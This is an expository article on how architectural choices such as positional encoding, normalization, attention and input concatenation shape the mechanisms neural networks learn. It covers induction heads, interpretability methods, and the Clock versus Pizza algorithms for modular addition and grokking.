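# How architectural choices shape the mechanisms a neural network learns

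## Architectural choices and how learned mechanisms are identified

A neural network's architecture, which people design, specifies which operations the network performs, in what order, and on vectors of what size. Training then adjusts the weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside those operations, until the network's outputs fit the data. Engineers mostly choose an architecture for speed, stability and accuracy, but the choice can also affect how the trained network reaches its answers. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what happens inside trained networks.

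Suppose two language models learn from the same text and differ only in how they mark position. The first has a learned vector for each position in the text, and the second rotates some of its internal vectors. Even if they reach the same loss, the average error of their predictions, we can't tell from it whether they compute their answers the same way. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an extreme case in which a recurrent network, which feeds its state back into itself, and a feed-forward chain respond identically to every input at a chosen delay. No number of input–output trials at that delay can distinguish them, but recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

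### One token through a transformer block

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It first turns each token into a vector. This is the start of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two blocks, attention and an MLP. In the Llama family of models both follow one update rule, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give in essentially this form:

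$$h \leftarrow h + F(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)), \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at one token, $d$ is its number of entries and $F$ is the block. (Attention also takes the streams of earlier tokens as input.) Normalization rescales the vector to a standard length, so the block receives its direction but not its original length. Only the block's input is normalized; the stream itself changes only by addition. Engineers call this arrangement pre-norm.

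Attention heads move information between positions. From each normalized stream a head computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, multiplying by a learned matrix for each. The weight that position $t$ gives to position $s$ is then

$$a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. This function, the softmax, turns match scores into positive weights that sum to one. The sum stops at $t$ because a causal mask hides later tokens. The head adds up the values with these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the stream at $t$.

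The MLP then works on each position separately. In its classic form it computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, which expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, applies an activation function $\sigma$ to each, and projects the result back. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary.

Designs differ at four places along this path.

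- **Positional encoding.** Apart from the mask, nothing in the softmax formula depends on word order. Some models add a learned vector for each position to the token's first vector. RoPE rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to position, ALiBi lowers the match score as distance grows, and NoPE models have only the mask.
- **Normalization.** Designers choose both the formula and where it sits, and the placement has side effects, among them a part in attention sinks, tokens that draw heavy attention whatever their content.
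- **Activation function.** ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, GELU is a smooth relative of it, and SwiGLU multiplies two projections of the input together.
- **Attention.** Heads may each have their own keys and values or share them. Other designs compress them, skip most positions, or replace some attention layers with recurrent ones.

Three small models from *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) show how these choices combine in practice:

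| | GPT-2 small | BLOOM-560M | Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | learned vectors | ALiBi | RoPE |
| Normalization | LayerNorm | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
| Activation | GELU | GELU | SwiGLU |
| Attention | separate keys and values per head | separate keys and values per head | 14 query heads share 2 sets of keys and values |

Designers have not converged on one attention design since. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists eleven leading open-weight models as of September 22, 2026. K2-Horizon uses full attention with shared keys and values, while Kimi K3 has three recurrent layers for every layer of compressed attention.

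### Circuits and the induction head

A circuit is a set of connected components in a network that together carry out one identifiable computation. The standard example is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines induction heads in 34 transformers over the course of training.

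In the sequence A B C A B, C comes next if the pattern repeats. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. The stream at C then holds both "C" and "preceded by B". In the second layer, the induction head computes a query from the final B that matches keys encoding "preceded by B", so softmax puts most of the attention weight on the position of C. The value there encodes C, and the head's output raises the logit for C. The circuit doesn't depend on which tokens A, B and C are, so it also works for pairs that never occurred together in training.

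A one-layer attention-only model cannot form this circuit because its key at C comes only from C's own vector and position, so it contains nothing about B for the query to match. Some newer designs remove this limit by giving every token direct access to its predecessor. Consistent with this explanation, Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones.

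In larger models, Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by their behaviour. On repeated random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's logit. This test doesn't identify which earlier components supply the head's input, and they may be more elaborate than a single previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues were also careful about their wider claim that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context, because their evidence for it is causal in small models and correlational in large ones.

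### Ablation, interchange and probes

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used all three of the main tools for identifying circuits on one mechanism. Tokenizers often split words into fragments, which the model must reassemble. To study this, they took English words that the tokenizer of Llama 2 7B keeps whole and split them artificially. They then compared the residual stream at the last fragment, near the end of the network, with the residual stream for the intact word. The similarity, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction, was 0.91 for "po|or" but only 0.48 for "err|or".

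An interchange intervention replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from a run on another input, the donor. Busigin and Pinter copied one attention output, at the second fragment in layer 1 (counting from 0), from the run on "po|or" into the run on "err|or". Across 6,409 such pairs, the swap closed 53% of the gap to the donor's word. In pairs that share the first fragment, such as "fo|lder" and "fo|od", the same swap closed 1% of the gap, while swapping the MLP's output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings over the first fragment, and the MLP combines it with the second.

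This is strong evidence that a component carries the information, because the swap changes the result in the direction the hypothesis predicts. But it doesn't rule out other components carrying the same information. The evidence also depends on the sample of prompts. Researchers usually say that a set of heads "suffices" if the swap works on more than, say, 90% of prompts. He et al. tested false claims of this kind, where the true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, and estimates from 100 prompts supported them 38% of the time.

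Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or an average value and measures the damage. Zeroing the layer-1 MLP at the last fragment cut the similarity from 0.95 to 0.78, while zeroing any MLP beyond layer 3 had almost no effect. Damage shows that the network needs the component on those inputs, but not what the component contributed. An absence of damage proves little, because another part of the network may do the same job.

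A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a frozen network's activations. Busigin and Pinter trained one on the stream in layer 2 to predict whether the model would reassemble a word. Given one success and one failure, the probe ranked them correctly 94% of the time, but it fell to chance when the labels were shuffled. The researchers kept only the best and worst fifths of the words, which makes the task easier. A successful probe shows that a linear classifier can extract the information from the activations, but not that the model uses it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. A failed probe does not show that the information is missing. One common safeguard is a control task, in which the same kind of probe learns random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels means little.

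None of these tools guarantees that the circuit someone finds is the only one. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), twenty runs of one search algorithm on the model Pythia-160M, for a single task, found 11,112 different connections, of which only 50 appeared in all twenty runs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits with different structures can be functionally interchangeable. Two architectures with different-looking circuits may therefore work more similarly than those circuits suggest.

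### What a design can express, what training finds, what an observer can read

An architectural change can act in three ways that are easy to confuse. First, it may alter expressivity, the range of computations the network can represent with some setting of its weights. One-layer attention-only models fail at induction because of a limit on expressivity. Such results go back to 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert worked out what some early neural networks could and could not represent.

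The change may instead alter the inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to reach one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. Proving that a design can represent an algorithm does not show how often training will find it. In a study by He and colleagues, 30 recurrent networks of one design learned to track whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones, all with 100% accuracy. The smallest set of units that carried the answer, at a 90% threshold, had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

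The change may also affect only readability, meaning how much an observer can extract afterwards. The main obstacle is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions but many more that are nearly perpendicular, so a network can give each feature its own direction with a little interference. Single neurons then respond to several unrelated things, and examining them one by one explains little. Barez and colleagues note that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that neurons can respond to unrelated things even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Either way, failing to find a clean circuit doesn't show that the network lacks one.

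### Universality, and what a fair comparison controls

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes the universality hypothesis as the claim that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. If this is true, what researchers learn about one model carries over to others. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which the same algorithms recur, from a strong one, in which the internal representations also converge, and find the weak version better supported. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes an intermediate view, that networks trained from different random starts learn the same features up to a rotation, so their activations match after alignment even though their weights look unrelated.

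The hypothesis leaves "similar" undefined. Researchers can learn which similarities matter by changing one architectural element and checking whether the network still learns the same circuit. This requires a way to decide whether networks with different parts have the same mechanism. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats two networks as sharing an interpretation if interventions on each have the effects that one explicit algorithm predicts.

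Busigin and Pinter found the same two-stage word-assembly mechanism in all twelve models they examined, from eight families, which favours weak universality. The depth differed by position encoding: models with RoPE did most of the assembly within 1 to 5 layers, models with learned positions took 5 to 10, and the one ALiBi model fell in between. Busigin and Pinter suggest, but have not tested, that a head with access to relative position can pick out the previous token in one step, whereas a network with learned positions must first compute the distance. Width, depth, parameter count, tokenizer, activation function and training text all vary within both the RoPE and learned-position groups, so none of them separates the groups as position encoding does. However, these finished models differ in many ways at once, and a controlled experiment would train pairs that differ only in the encoding.

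Even such pairs can mislead if they come from one random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and often the order of the data. He and colleagues examined ten training runs of Pythia-160M that differ only in seed. The models completed sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the answer is Mary. All ten runs were 91 to 99% accurate. One head was enough to carry the answer in two runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three, while the smallest set found in the remaining run had five. If someone trained one model of each design and found one head in the first and three in the second, they couldn't attribute the difference to the designs, because a change of seed alone can produce it.

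*Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) reports a similar spread. In 13 of 25 training settings, its measure of mechanism, a fraction between 0 and 1, varied by more than 0.3 across three seeds. Averages over many runs still followed the training data fairly well, which is a good reason to use more seeds.

The mechanism identified also depends on when training stops. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100% from step 20,000 onward, but over the same period the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

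The learning rate, the size of each training step, is harder to control fairly. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained 19 modified transformers and a baseline on the same data with the same learning rate. Only two modifications beat the baseline convincingly at 1.2 billion parameters. One of these, a mixed normalization scheme, then failed to train at 3 billion on all three seeds. A different learning rate might have prevented this failure. A shared rate favours designs that train well at that rate, while tuning each design separately gives an advantage to those tuned more thoroughly. Testing the same range of rates for every design is fairer, but it multiplies the number of training runs.

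Some architectural changes add parameters as a side effect. SwiGLU has three weight matrices where the classic MLP has two, so at equal width it has 50% more parameters, and any difference in mechanism could come from size.

Finally, the networks being compared need matching final losses, because one that is further along in training may have formed a circuit that the other will form later. But matching the loss is not enough. When Zhao and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which scores each position independently, the final loss was only 2.4% higher than the baseline's, but average accuracy on twelve benchmarks fell by 16 percentage points.

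## Modular addition: does attention decide which algorithm is learned?

Modular addition is addition that wraps round at a fixed number $p$, as hours do on a clock face. With $p=59$, 40 + 30 gives 11. The task suits interpretability research because its mathematics is well understood and researchers can check a network's answer to every possible sum. The first strong claim that architecture determines which algorithm a network learns also concerned this task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, varying how freely attention responds to the input, and reported two different algorithms for the same sums.

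### The attention rate

The networks receive two tokens, $a$ and $b$, and must output $(a+b) \bmod 59$. Zhong and colleagues trained them on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs and kept only the networks that answered all the remaining pairs correctly. The basic model has one layer, four attention heads, a ReLU MLP and no normalization. It learns a vector, called an embedding, for each number.

The attention rate $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 and blends the learned attention weights $A$ with a matrix of ones, $J$:

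$$A' = \alpha A + (1-\alpha) J$$

The model has ordinary attention at $\alpha = 1$ and uniform attention at $\alpha = 0$, where every position gets the same weight regardless of the input.

An attention head multiplies its attention weights by its values. If the weight depends on one number and the value on the other, the head's output contains a product of terms from both. With uniform attention, the weights are constant, so everything before the MLP is linear in the two embeddings and any multiplication has to happen in the MLP.

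### Two ways to add on a circle

In many of the trained networks, the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 58 lie on circles. Each circle has a frequency $f$, and moving from one number to the next turns the point by an angle $\omega = 2\pi f/p$. On that circle the embedding of $a$ is

$$E_a = (\cos \omega a,\ \sin \omega a)$$

The first algorithm, the Clock, adds the two angles. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described it in a transformer with ordinary attention. It relies on two identities from trigonometry:

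$$\cos \omega(a+b) = \cos \omega a \cos \omega b - \sin \omega a \sin \omega b$$
$$\sin \omega(a+b) = \sin \omega a \cos \omega b + \cos \omega a \sin \omega b$$

Every term on the right is a product of something computed from $a$ and something computed from $b$, which is where attention helps. The network then compares the resulting point with the direction of each candidate answer $c$, which gives the logit

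$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos \omega(a+b-c)$$

This reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer.

The Pizza averages the two embeddings instead:

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\,\left(\cos\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The midpoint lies in the direction of half the summed angle, or exactly opposite if the first factor is negative. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the lines for different answers cut the disc into slices, hence the name. To get from the line to the answer, the network has to double the angle. Opposite directions have the same doubled angle, so this also removes the ambiguity of sign. ReLU neurons can do it approximately, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ and $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The logit becomes

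$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{\pi f(a-b)}{p}\right| \cos \omega(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor makes the Pizza weak on some pairs of inputs, a problem the Clock doesn't have. For example, $a=40$ and $b=11$ have a sum of 51 and a difference of 29, which is almost half of 59. At frequency 1, the two points are therefore nearly opposite each other, and their midpoint is almost at the centre. The factor is about 0.027, and the logit for 51 is only 0.00015 higher than the logit for 52. At frequency 2, the two points are almost on top of each other, the factor is about 0.999, and the logit for 51 is 0.023 higher. A Pizza network therefore needs several frequencies, so that pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

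### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues first compared a network that used uniform attention with one that learned its attention. When they edited the embeddings to leave only one circle, the uniform-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the network failed completely at certain values of $a-b$, as the Pizza formula predicts. The learned-attention network's accuracy did not depend on $a-b$. With three circles, the uniform-attention network reached 91.4% accuracy and the learned-attention network reached 100%.

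On single circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the uniform network's logits, and the Clock formula explained 75%. The wrong formula can fit this well because the two overlap a great deal. When Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated artificial logits from each formula in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, the other formula still explained 81% of the variance. A good fit to one formula is therefore weak evidence that a network uses it unless the other has also been tested.

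To classify networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two metrics. One, gradient symmetricity, is the average cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the two input embeddings, $E_a$ and $E_b$. If the network uses only the sum $E_a+E_b$, the two gradients are identical and the score is 1. In a Clock, the gradient for one number depends on the other number, so the two gradients generally differ. The uniform-attention network scored 0.99 and the learned-attention network scored 0.33.

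Distance irrelevance measures whether the logit of the correct answer, $L_{ab}$, depends on the difference between the inputs:

$$q = \frac{\text{average over } d \text{ of } \mathrm{std}(L_{ab} \text{ where } a-b=d)}{\mathrm{std}(L_{ab} \text{ over all pairs})}$$

In a Pizza, the difference $d$ determines the correct logit, so the logit varies little when $d$ is held constant, and $q$ is low. The uniform-attention network had a $q$ of 0.17, and the learned-attention network had a $q$ of 0.85.

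Zhong and colleagues treat a low $q$ as the sign of a Pizza and use symmetric gradients to rule out a Clock. Neither metric gives direct evidence that a network multiplies. An ideal Clock gives the correct answer a logit of exactly 1 for every pair, so a high $q$ only means that any variation in that logit does not follow $a-b$.

### The reported transition

Zhong and colleagues then trained many one-layer networks with attention rates drawn at random between 0 and 1. At a width of 128, networks with low rates scored as Pizzas and networks with high rates as Clocks, with a sharp change in between. When they also varied the width from 32 to 512, wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn the Clock, and the boundary between the two algorithms was almost a straight line. They attribute this to the linear layers becoming more capable with width, while an attention weight remains a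 single number at any width.

Zhong and colleagues' own results suggest that attention changes the odds of each algorithm but does not determine which one a network learns. At a width of 1,024, after several tries, they obtained a network with full attention that scored as a clear Pizza instead of a Clock, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. Their plots also include only networks with circular embeddings, which were 34% of the successful one-layer runs and between 6 and 12% of the runs with two to four layers. Most of the networks had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves, and the paper leaves the algorithms these networks learned for future work.

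### How an MLP doubles an angle

Zhong and colleagues showed that the MLP in a Pizza network doubles the angle, mostly by checking its outputs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how it does so. Each neuron responds to one main frequency with some phase $\phi$, a shift that sets where on the circle it responds most. Its effect on the logits has almost exactly twice that phase. Since the phases are spread fairly evenly round the circle, summing over the neurons approximates an integral:

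$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{\omega(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(\omega c+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\omega(a+b-c)$$

Each neuron supplies one rectangle in the estimate of the area under the curve. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, this estimate's error was only 3 to 5%. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same phase doubling in networks without attention, where the neurons' individual errors cancel in a kind of majority vote.

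Yip and colleagues also ran into a puzzle. Their network had uniform attention and should have been a Pizza, yet the Clock formula fitted its logits better, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86. The explanation is that most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to

$$-\cos \omega(a-b)\,\cos \omega(a+b-c)$$

For 40 and 11 at frequency 1, the first part, including the minus sign, is about +0.999. The extra term is therefore strongest where the Pizza's own signal almost vanishes, and it compensates for that weakness. (Zhong and colleagues had seen related "accompanying pizzas" in their embeddings, but these contributed little to the final predictions.) A network can thus average its inputs and still produce logits that look like a Clock's, so the logits alone are a poor guide to how the network computed them.

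### One strategy at the level of the whole network

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, challenged the idea that there are two algorithms. They trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, including the uniform and learned-attention designs of Zhong and colleagues, and argued that all these networks follow one strategy, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem.

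The exact theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 meets both conditions. This works because 91 is 7 × 13, but 59 is prime and can't be split into smaller factors.

At each frequency, the networks give high logits to the correct answer and to its neighbours on that frequency's circle. McCracken and colleagues call such a group of neighbours an approximate coset. If the correct answer is 51, for example, its nearest neighbours at frequency 1 are 50 and 52. At frequency 2 they are 21 and 22, because doubling 21, 51 and 22 modulo 59 gives 42, 43 and 44. Since the neighbours change from one frequency to the next, only the correct answer gets a high logit at every frequency, and it has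 the highest total when the network adds up the logits.

How many frequencies does this take? McCracken and colleagues considered an idealized network that adds $m$ cosines of equal size, with frequencies chosen at random. They proved that the correct answer beats every rival by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, if

$$m > \frac{2\ln p - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

For $p=59$, $\rho=0.9$ and $\delta=0.1$, five frequencies are enough to give the correct answer a logit of 5, more than 0.5 above any other. The number of frequencies required grows only logarithmically with $p$, and the number that trained networks used grew in the same way.

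This is good evidence for a shared strategy, but it doesn't refute Zhong and colleagues. The strategy is to combine several frequencies, and a network could compute each one with either a Clock or a Pizza. McCracken and colleagues accept this and describe the two circuits as different ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm. They use "algorithm" for what the whole network does, whereas Zhong and colleagues use it for what happens at a single frequency.

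Architecture also affects how many frequencies a network uses, which neither label describes. MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use every available frequency (29 for $p=59$). Adding either a learned embedding or a second hidden layer greatly reduces the number, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

### Disc or torus

*On the geometry and topology of representations*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers, makes the stronger claim that Clock and Pizza networks are nearly the same at a single frequency too. If this is right, they are no longer a counterexample to the universality hypothesis.

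The argument starts from what McCracken and colleagues call a simple neuron. Before the activation function, a simple neuron in the first MLP layer has the value

$$N(a,b) = \cos(\omega a+\phi_L)+\cos(\omega b+\phi_R)$$

The formula adds two terms, one for each input, each with its own phase. McCracken and colleagues found that it fits first-layer neurons well in MLPs and in transformers with either kind of attention. They also replaced neurons with their fitted formulas, and the networks kept their accuracy in most of the training settings tested. This is stronger evidence than a good fit because it tests whether the networks need anything the formula leaves out.

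Now take all the neurons with the same frequency. If each one has equal phases, $\phi_L=\phi_R=\phi$, its value expands to

$$N = \cos\phi\,(\cos\omega a+\cos\omega b)-\sin\phi\,(\sin\omega a+\sin\omega b)$$

The neurons' values depend only on the two quantities in brackets, however many neurons there are. These are the coordinates of $E_a+E_b$, and they fill a disc as $a$ and $b$ vary, which is the geometry of the Pizza algorithm. If the two phases vary independently, the neurons' values depend on four quantities: $\cos\omega a$, $\sin\omega a$, $\cos\omega b$ and $\sin\omega b$. These keep a separate angle for each input and trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the coordinates for $a$ to those for $b$ flattens the torus into the disc.

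The Clock's point, $(\cos\omega(a+b), \sin\omega(a+b))$, appears in neither case. This follows directly from the assumption that the neurons are simple, since a simple neuron contains no products of $a$ and $b$. The theorem therefore can't show that Clocks don't occur, so whether they do has to be tested by measuring trained networks.

The most striking measurement uses two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, labelled Pizza and Clock. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of values varies most. For one frequency in each network, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' values, so both networks had a disc. This tightly limits how unequal the phases in the Clock network can be. If a neuron's phases differ by $\delta$, a share $\sin^2(\delta/2)$ of its variance falls outside the disc, so 1% corresponds to a difference of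 only about 11 degrees. The Clock network's neurons were also most active when $a$ and $b$ were close and less active as they moved apart, a pattern Zhong and colleagues had associated with the Pizza.

The follow-up also trained hundreds of new networks, since a single released Clock is a small sample. With either kind of attention, most neurons peaked near $a=b$, as equal phases imply. A separate analysis of networks with one to three layers counted the holes in the learned shapes and found mostly discs in the first layer for both kinds of attention. However, these experiments used 90% of the pairs for training, instead of Zhong and colleagues' 80%, and a different weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The conclusion that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice" is therefore better supported for the new settings than for the original ones.

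### Adding or concatenating the inputs

The torus does occur in MLPs that receive the two embeddings concatenated into one vector. In a plain MLP that adds the embeddings first, each neuron applies the same weights to both numbers, so its two phases must be equal. Concatenation gives each neuron separate weights for $a$ and $b$, so the phases can differ. In the concatenated networks, four directions each explained about 25% of the variance, as the theorem predicts for a torus.

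This is partly because a plain MLP that adds inputs from a shared embedding can't give its neurons unequal phases. But a concatenating MLP could still form a disc by learning the same weights for both halves, though training doesn't usually find that solution. Conversely, when Zhong and colleagues gave an adding MLP a separate embedding for each input, which let it keep the two numbers apart, it scored roughly the same as with a shared embedding. So the choice between adding and concatenating affects both which solutions are possible and which one training finds.

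Networks that concatenate their inputs also show that a high distance irrelevance doesn't prove that attention multiplied the inputs, because these networks have no attention and still score very high. In Sager and colleagues' networks, distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990, compared with 0.85 for the original Clock. Sager and colleagues conclude that their networks are not Pizzas, and support this with a separate test, in which adding the Pizza formula to the Clock formula barely improved the fit. *On the geometry and topology of representations* suggests that both metrics actually detect whether the neurons' two phases differ.

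Some difference between uniform and learned attention remains. The follow-up compared designs using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that is near zero when they are alike. The values below are best compared within a row.

| Property compared | Uniform and learned attention | MLPs that add and MLPs that concatenate |
|---|---|---|
| Input pair at which each neuron peaks | 0.03 | 0.29 |
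| Distance irrelevance | 0.21 | 1.25 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.77 | 1.38 |

The follow-up describes the two kinds of attention as very close under all these metrics. That is hard to accept for gradient symmetricity, since 0.77 is more than half the distance between adding and concatenating. The difference likely arises because some neurons in the learned-attention networks carry an extra term that depends directly on $a+b$, which requires multiplication. So attention does multiply, but only weakly, and most of the computation still goes through the disc.

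Whether two networks count as having the same algorithm depends on how closely they are compared. As whole networks, all these designs combine a set of frequencies to single out the answer. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), which used only one seed, likewise found that two MLPs and a transformer trained on modular addition all had embeddings built from a few frequencies. In the first layer, however, concatenation produces a torus, while the other designs mostly produce a disc. Learned and uniform attention also differ in their gradients.

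Papers from 2026 still treat the Clock and the Pizza as separate solutions. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which studies modular multiplication, cites them as two algorithms and also cites the proposal that unifies them. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (Yildirim, 2026) also calls the Pizza memorization-heavy. That description doesn't fit the original results, in which the networks that scored as Pizzas answered every held-out pair correctly.

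The right level of description depends on what we want to predict. The shared strategy is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network needs for a larger $p$. But predicting which sums a single frequency handles badly requires knowing whether the first layer has a disc or a torus. On a disc, a pair of nearly opposite numbers, such as 40 and 11, lands close to the centre and gives a weak signal, while on a torus every pair produces activity of about the same strength.

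## Normalization placement and how soon modular addition generalizes

The networks in the previous section had all finished learning modular addition. Architecture also affects how long a network takes to learn, and on this task the time depends a lot on which vectors the transformer normalizes.

In grokking, a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on half of all division problems modulo 97. The transformer got nearly all of these right within 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do as well on the other half.

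Most experiments on normalization follow the set-up in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). A one-layer transformer without normalization learns to add modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and is tested on the rest. Training uses weight decay, and each epoch is one update on the whole training set. The network soon gets every training pair right but generalizes only after about 10,000 epochs.

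Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit for adding on circles forms before test accuracy jumps. When they removed everything except the circuit's main frequencies, the loss fell steadily while the full network still performed poorly on test data. The jump came later, as weight decay removed the memorized answers that interfered with the circuit. An architectural change could therefore make the network generalize sooner by helping the circuit form or by making memorization harder.

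### Moving one normalization layer

Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, added layer normalization to this transformer at different places. For a vector $z$ it computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(z) = \frac{z-\mathrm{mean}(z)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(z)+\varepsilon}}\cdot\gamma+\beta$$

where training sets $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. Each variant ran for 10,000 epochs on five seeds, with the same learning rate and weight decay. Networks that normalized only the MLP's input generalized first. Next came those that normalized the inputs to both the MLP and attention, then those that normalized only attention's input, and last those with no normalization. The final two were close together. How quickly a variant fitted the training pairs did not predict how soon it generalized.

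Singh and colleagues then normalized the input to attention's values separately from the input to its queries and keys. Normalizing only the input to the values sped up generalization considerably, though not as much as normalizing the MLP's input. When they normalized only the input to the queries and keys, the network did not generalize within the 10,000 epochs. The main ordering was similar with RMSNorm and in three-layer transformers.

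To check whether the variants learned the same kind of solution, Singh and colleagues used a Fourier transform to split the embeddings into circular frequencies, then compared the variation between frequencies with the variation within them. A ratio above 1 indicates clear periodic structure. All four variants in the main comparison passed this threshold, in the same order as they generalized. Placement therefore changed when the models learned the solution, but not its general kind. The MLPs may still differ, because periodic embeddings are compatible with both the Clock and Pizza algorithms.

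The timing of such a measurement also matters. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026), 87% of the embedding's compression into fewer dimensions came before generalization when the model had no layer normalization, compared with only 25% when it did. Comparing the two models at the moment they generalize would therefore measure them at different stages of compression.

### Vector length as a shortcut

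Singh and colleagues propose that an MLP can use the length of its input vector as a shortcut for memorizing. Once a network ranks the right answer first for every training pair, doubling all its logits lowers the loss without changing any answers. Training therefore tends to make vectors longer. If the length also differs from pair to pair, the MLP can use it to fit the training answers without finding the circular pattern.

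When its input is normalized, the MLP has to use the input's direction, which the circular solution also requires. Normalizing the values removes only part of the shortcut, because attention's output is just one of the vectors that add up to the MLP's input.

To test this, Singh and colleagues trained a network without normalization. At every step, they also computed the training loss with the MLP's input scaled to length 1. This second loss was far higher than the ordinary one. It rose during memorization and fell as the network generalized.

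The result shows that the network is sensitive to length, but not that it uses length to tell pairs apart. Singh and colleagues write the MLP with ReLU neurons and no bias terms, so dividing its input by 10 divides its output by 10. The loss might rise only because the MLP's contribution is too small relative to the rest of the residual stream. Scaling every input to the average length instead of to 1 would be a better test.

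The explanation for queries and keys is different and involves the entropy of attention, which measures how evenly a head spreads its weight. For three tokens, entropy ranges from 0, when one token gets all the weight, to $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, when all three get equal weight. Singh and colleagues found lower entropy when they normalized the inputs to queries and keys. The last position has to combine $a$ and $b$, so a head that attends to only one of them misses half the information it needs. This would also explain why normalizing all of attention's input hardly helps, since the benefit from the values and the harm from the queries and keys largely cancel. However, low entropy could be a symptom of failing to generalize as well as a cause.

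Two other interventions support the part of the account about length. Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026), in *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, left the architecture alone and added a penalty to the loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\left(\lVert h\rVert-\sqrt{d}\right)^2$$

The penalty grows as a hidden vector's length moves away from $\sqrt{d}$. With it, an MLP learning addition modulo 97 generalized after 2,460 epochs, compared with 15,540 with strong weight decay. In a transformer the improvement was smaller, from 8,000 epochs to 5,200. A 10-million-parameter transformer learning three-digit addition generalized after 9,800 steps instead of 22,500. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the gain in this larger model was modest because its layer normalization already removes part of the effect.

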